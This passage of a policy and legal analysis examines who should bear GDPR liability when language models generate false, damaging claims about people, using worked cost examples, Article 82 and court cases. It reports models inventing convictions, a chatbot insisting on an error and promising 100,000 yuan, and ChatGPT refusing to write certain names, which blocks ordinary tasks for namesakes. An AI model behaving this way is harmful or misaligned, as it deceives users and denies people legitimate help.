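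Suppose 100 agencies build assistants on the same model. Each year the model generates one false, damaging claim per agency, and each claim does €5,000 of harm. The developer could prevent 80 of the 100 claims by retraining the model for €150,000 a year. Alternatively, each agency could halve its own expected claims by buying a filter for €4,000 a year. These numbers are invented.

Retraining is clearly worthwhile, because it prevents €400,000 of harm for €150,000. Filters for everyone would cost €400,000 and prevent only €250,000 of harm. What the companies actually do depends on who pays the victims:

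| Who pays | What they compare | Result | Claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agencies | A €4,000 filter saves each agency €2,500 | Nobody acts | 100 |
| Only the developer | €150,000 of retraining saves €400,000 | The developer retrains | 20 |
| Both, half each | Retraining saves the developer €200,000 | The developer retrains | 20 |
| Only the developer, but one victim in ten finds out | Retraining saves €40,000 | Nobody acts | 100 |

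If only the agencies pay for false claims, they could in theory fund the retraining together for €1,500 each, and it would save each of them €4,000. But an agency that contributed nothing would benefit just as much, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A competing developer could also sell a more careful model at a higher price, but agencies could choose it for its accuracy only if they could compare models' error rates on claims about ordinary people. OpenAI's latest system cards do not include those figures.

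In this example, the developer retrains if its share of the cost, multiplied by the proportion of victims who claim, is more than 37.5% (€150,000 divided by €400,000). A developer that pays half the cost therefore retrains if every victim claims (50%), but not if only half of them do (25%).

The proportion of victims who file claims is probably the weakest part of the system. Holmen and Bernklau found false statements about themselves by asking a chatbot about their own names. Applicants cannot do that with an agency's private assistant, so making the developer a controller may have little effect unless the agency also has to tell applicants what the assistant generated about them.

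A regulator can make up for some of the missing claims because it can investigate without waiting for each victim to claim. If only one victim in ten claimed, the developer would retrain the model if doing so avoided an expected fine of more than €110,000.

### When the developer cannot fix the error

The calculation changes for claims that arise when an assistant mixes up web pages about different people. Suppose there are another 100 of these a year, again one per agency and €5,000 each, and that retraining does not prevent them. But each agency could prevent 80% of its claims by adding the applicant's town and past employers to its searches and discarding pages that do not match, which would cost it €1,000 a year.

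An agency that has to pay for its own mix-ups makes the check, because spending €1,000 on it saves €4,000. If only the developer pays, the agency has no financial reason to check. The developer could then require the check in its terms, charge more or withdraw the product, but it would struggle to tell whether 100 agencies complied with such a requirement.

One company should not be held responsible for everything simply because it is large or easy to sue. The developer is best placed to prevent invented claims, the agency can prevent many mix-ups, and a search supplier that cuts extracts too short can lengthen them. But checking for mix-ups would reduce applicants' privacy, because the agency would have to give its search supplier more details about every applicant.

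A developer could also prevent some mix-ups by training its model to indicate when it is choosing between several possible subjects, which the models in *Wrong with Confidence* rarely did. A court that divides responsibility by type of error would need to allow for errors that either of two companies could have prevented.

### Compensation under Article 82

Under Article 82 of the GDPR and its UK version, victims don't have to wait for compensation while companies settle how these duties are divided between them. Each controller or processor responsible for damage from the same processing owes the victim the whole amount (paragraph 4), and a company that pays in full can recover the others' shares from them (paragraph 5).

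Ana Berg could therefore claim the full €5,000 from the agency, the only company she knows. If the developer's training was the main cause, a court might hold the developer 70% responsible, and the agency could recover €3,500 from it. Berg would still have to prove a breach of the GDPR, actual damage and a link between the two. The CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness.

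Following the reasoning in the Like-button case, the developer could argue that generating the sentence and rejecting the applicant are separate stages rather than the "same processing", and that the lost job resulted from the second. The counterargument is that the agency rejected her because of the sentence, so both stages caused the harm. No reported judgment has applied Article 82 to a chain of events like this.

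The agency could also find it hard to recover the €3,500. It would need to show that the developer's model invented the conviction and that the agency's own search tool had not confused two people. It could not show this if nobody had kept the prompt and the retrieved pages. Article 82 therefore gives the agency a financial reason to keep records, within the GDPR's limits on storing personal data.

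A contract can remove the developer's financial reason to retrain the model without changing what the victim is paid. If the agency has promised to reimburse the developer for any claim about the assistant's output (an indemnity), the developer's share in the worked example falls to zero. The GDPR does not expressly prohibit such an indemnity, and an agency that has to accept standard terms can rarely refuse it.

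An agency's promise to indemnify the developer is worth little if the agency is insolvent, and a contract cannot transfer a regulator's order to correct the model. Depending on national law, a court might also refuse to let a company pass on a fine. If the developer instead promised to cover agencies' losses from claims its model invented, agencies would not have to prove the developer's share of responsibility in court each time, and the developer would save money by making the model guess less.

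### Cheaper ways to avoid paying

A company that has to pay for false claims may look for the cheapest way to avoid paying, which may not be the one that reduces errors. It could, for example, block people's names. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon unblocked it. ChatGPT also refused to write several other names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Hood had been the whistleblower in a bribery case, and had complained that ChatGPT falsely described him as guilty in it.

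OpenAI did not publish its reasons for blocking each name, so the link to Hood's complaint is plausible but inferred. Whatever the reason, a name block also affects people who share the name and never asked for one. A recruitment assistant with the same block could not summarise the CV of any applicant called Brian Hood, and a recruiter in a hurry might move on to the next candidate. Blocking can also be too broad for public figures, as when OpenAI told Schrems that it could suppress the wrong date only by blocking everything about him.

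The developer loses little by blocking a private person's name, because few users ask about that person, but others who share the name have no say in the decision. A block that also used the person's town or profession would affect fewer namesakes, but it would need more personal data and would miss answers that omitted those details.

A company may also prefer not to know how often its model is wrong. A developer that measures how often its model invents criminal convictions creates evidence that can be used against it, and an agency that keeps no records leaves applicants with nothing to request. Ignorance is a risky defence under the GDPR, since in *Russmedia* the CJEU asked what the operator ought to have known. Ignoring a specific complaint is riskier still, as Google's two refusals in Aachen showed. A regulator could reduce the temptation to avoid testing by treating regular tests as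 a reasonable step that counts in a company's favour.

A developer can also try to avoid liability by calling itself a processor. Under Article 82(2), a processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. The label in a standard contract does not determine whether the developer is a processor, but most applicants and small agencies would not challenge it in court. Worse, a developer could strengthen its legal argument by no longer monitoring how its model treats people and leaving every setting to its customers. The company most able to reduce invented claims would then be doing less about them.

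### Courts that ask whether the company was careless

Some legal systems make a company liable only if it was at fault. Two recent cases, neither about data protection, show how warnings and safeguards can protect a company in such systems. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in the US state of Georgia, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, ChatGPT falsely said that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement.

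In May 2025 the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about errors and he soon confirmed that the claim was false. It also found that Walters had suffered no actual damage and had not shown negligence, since OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on cases in which an employer believes a false claim about someone and refuses them a job.

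A chatbot gave a student false information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot maintained that the information was correct and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Cai reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed the student's claim for the money. The court held that an AI is not a legal person and that its promise did not bind the provider. It treated the chatbot as a service, for which the provider is liable only if at fault, and found no fault because the provider had given warnings and built safeguards against invented answers. The student had also shown no actual harm. The ruling is weak evidence of how a Chinese court would treat a chatbot's false claim that someone had been convicted of a crime, because a mistake about a campus does not injure anyone's reputation.

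The developer's incentive depends on what a court accepts as sufficient care. Suppose that in the worked example a warning costs the developer €10,000. If the warning is enough to avoid liability, the developer will add it instead of retraining the model, and all 100 claims will remain. If the court also expects any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, the developer will retrain. The 20 people whom the model still describes falsely would then receive nothing, whereas under strict liability the developer would have to pay them even if it had not been careless.

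The GDPR lies between these positions. The accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps, but the controller must be able to show that it took them. In a December 2023 case about a German health insurers' medical service, the CJEU held that a controller is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. Under the GDPR, OpenAI would therefore have to prove that it was not at fault, whereas Walters had to show what it did wrong. This would considerably help a claimant who cannot inspect OpenAI's training. The EDPB taskforce's preliminary view that warnings are not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle also makes this cheap option less attractive in the EU.

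### Evidence that duties changed conduct

Launch delays are the clearest sign that data protection law affects AI companies' decisions. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

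The causes of these delays, unlike the delays themselves, are partly inferred. GovAI used public sources to find the most likely reason in each case, and tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delayed or withheld releases mainly to regulation. It identifies data protection as the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. In at least one case the company gave the reason itself. Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that in June 2024 Meta publicly linked a delay in Europe to GDPR compliance and scrutiny by Ireland's DPC. Such statements also need some caution, because companies that dislike a law have an interest in blaming it.

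The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but GovAI found more delays in model releases in the EU. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models. If so, companies responded more to the likelihood of enforcement than to the wording of their duties. The delays have become rarer, and GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing in either market in the first five months of 2026.

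Delaying a launch is a poor way to protect people from false claims. An American user can still get the false claim that Holmen murdered his children from a model that is unavailable in Norway. Claude 3 Opus reached the EU as a web app 71 days after its US release, but businesses there could use its API from the start. In the meantime, other companies' products could use the model to generate claims about people, and responsibility for those claims is harder to assign.

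The DPC's September 2026 report on its supervision of AI should be better evidence, because the DPC supervises most of the large developers in the EU. The Data Protection Commission (2026) says it dealt with companies about some 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. This engagement is voluntary and usually takes place before launch, when a company can still change its design easily. According to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI accounts for 25% of this contact with controllers, and generative AI products account for 79% of the AI share.

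The DPC says it secured significant improvements in companies' legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and protection of children, but it does not list accuracy among them. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72% of the supervision unit's decisions involved transparency. The DPC's account supports the view that controllers change their products when a regulator asks detailed questions before launch. However, the DPC is describing its own success, and its account does not establish what the companies would have done without it.

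Nobody has shown that making a company the controller reduced its model's false claims about people. Error rates have fallen, but customers' demands could explain that equally well. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by roughly 60% on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and by about the same amount on the other two sets of questions. If data protection duties had driven the improvement, one would expect it to be larger on questions about people, but OpenAI published no separate figure for those.

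The changes that clearly followed from legal complaints were narrower. Google's overviews about the Munich publishers changed after the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google, and OpenAI offered to block names when Olejnik and Schrems complained. The Munich dispute was about personality law, and in the other two OpenAI suppressed answers without changing how its model handles people it has no information about.

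Regulators could test the effect more directly by asking each developer to measure, before every launch, how often its model makes false statements about private individuals who have agreed to take part, with and without web search. Comparing those figures before and after a decision on who the controller is, and with figures for questions that are not about people, would help separate the effect of the law from general improvements in accuracy. The DPC already receives risk assessments before launches and could ask for these figures in them.
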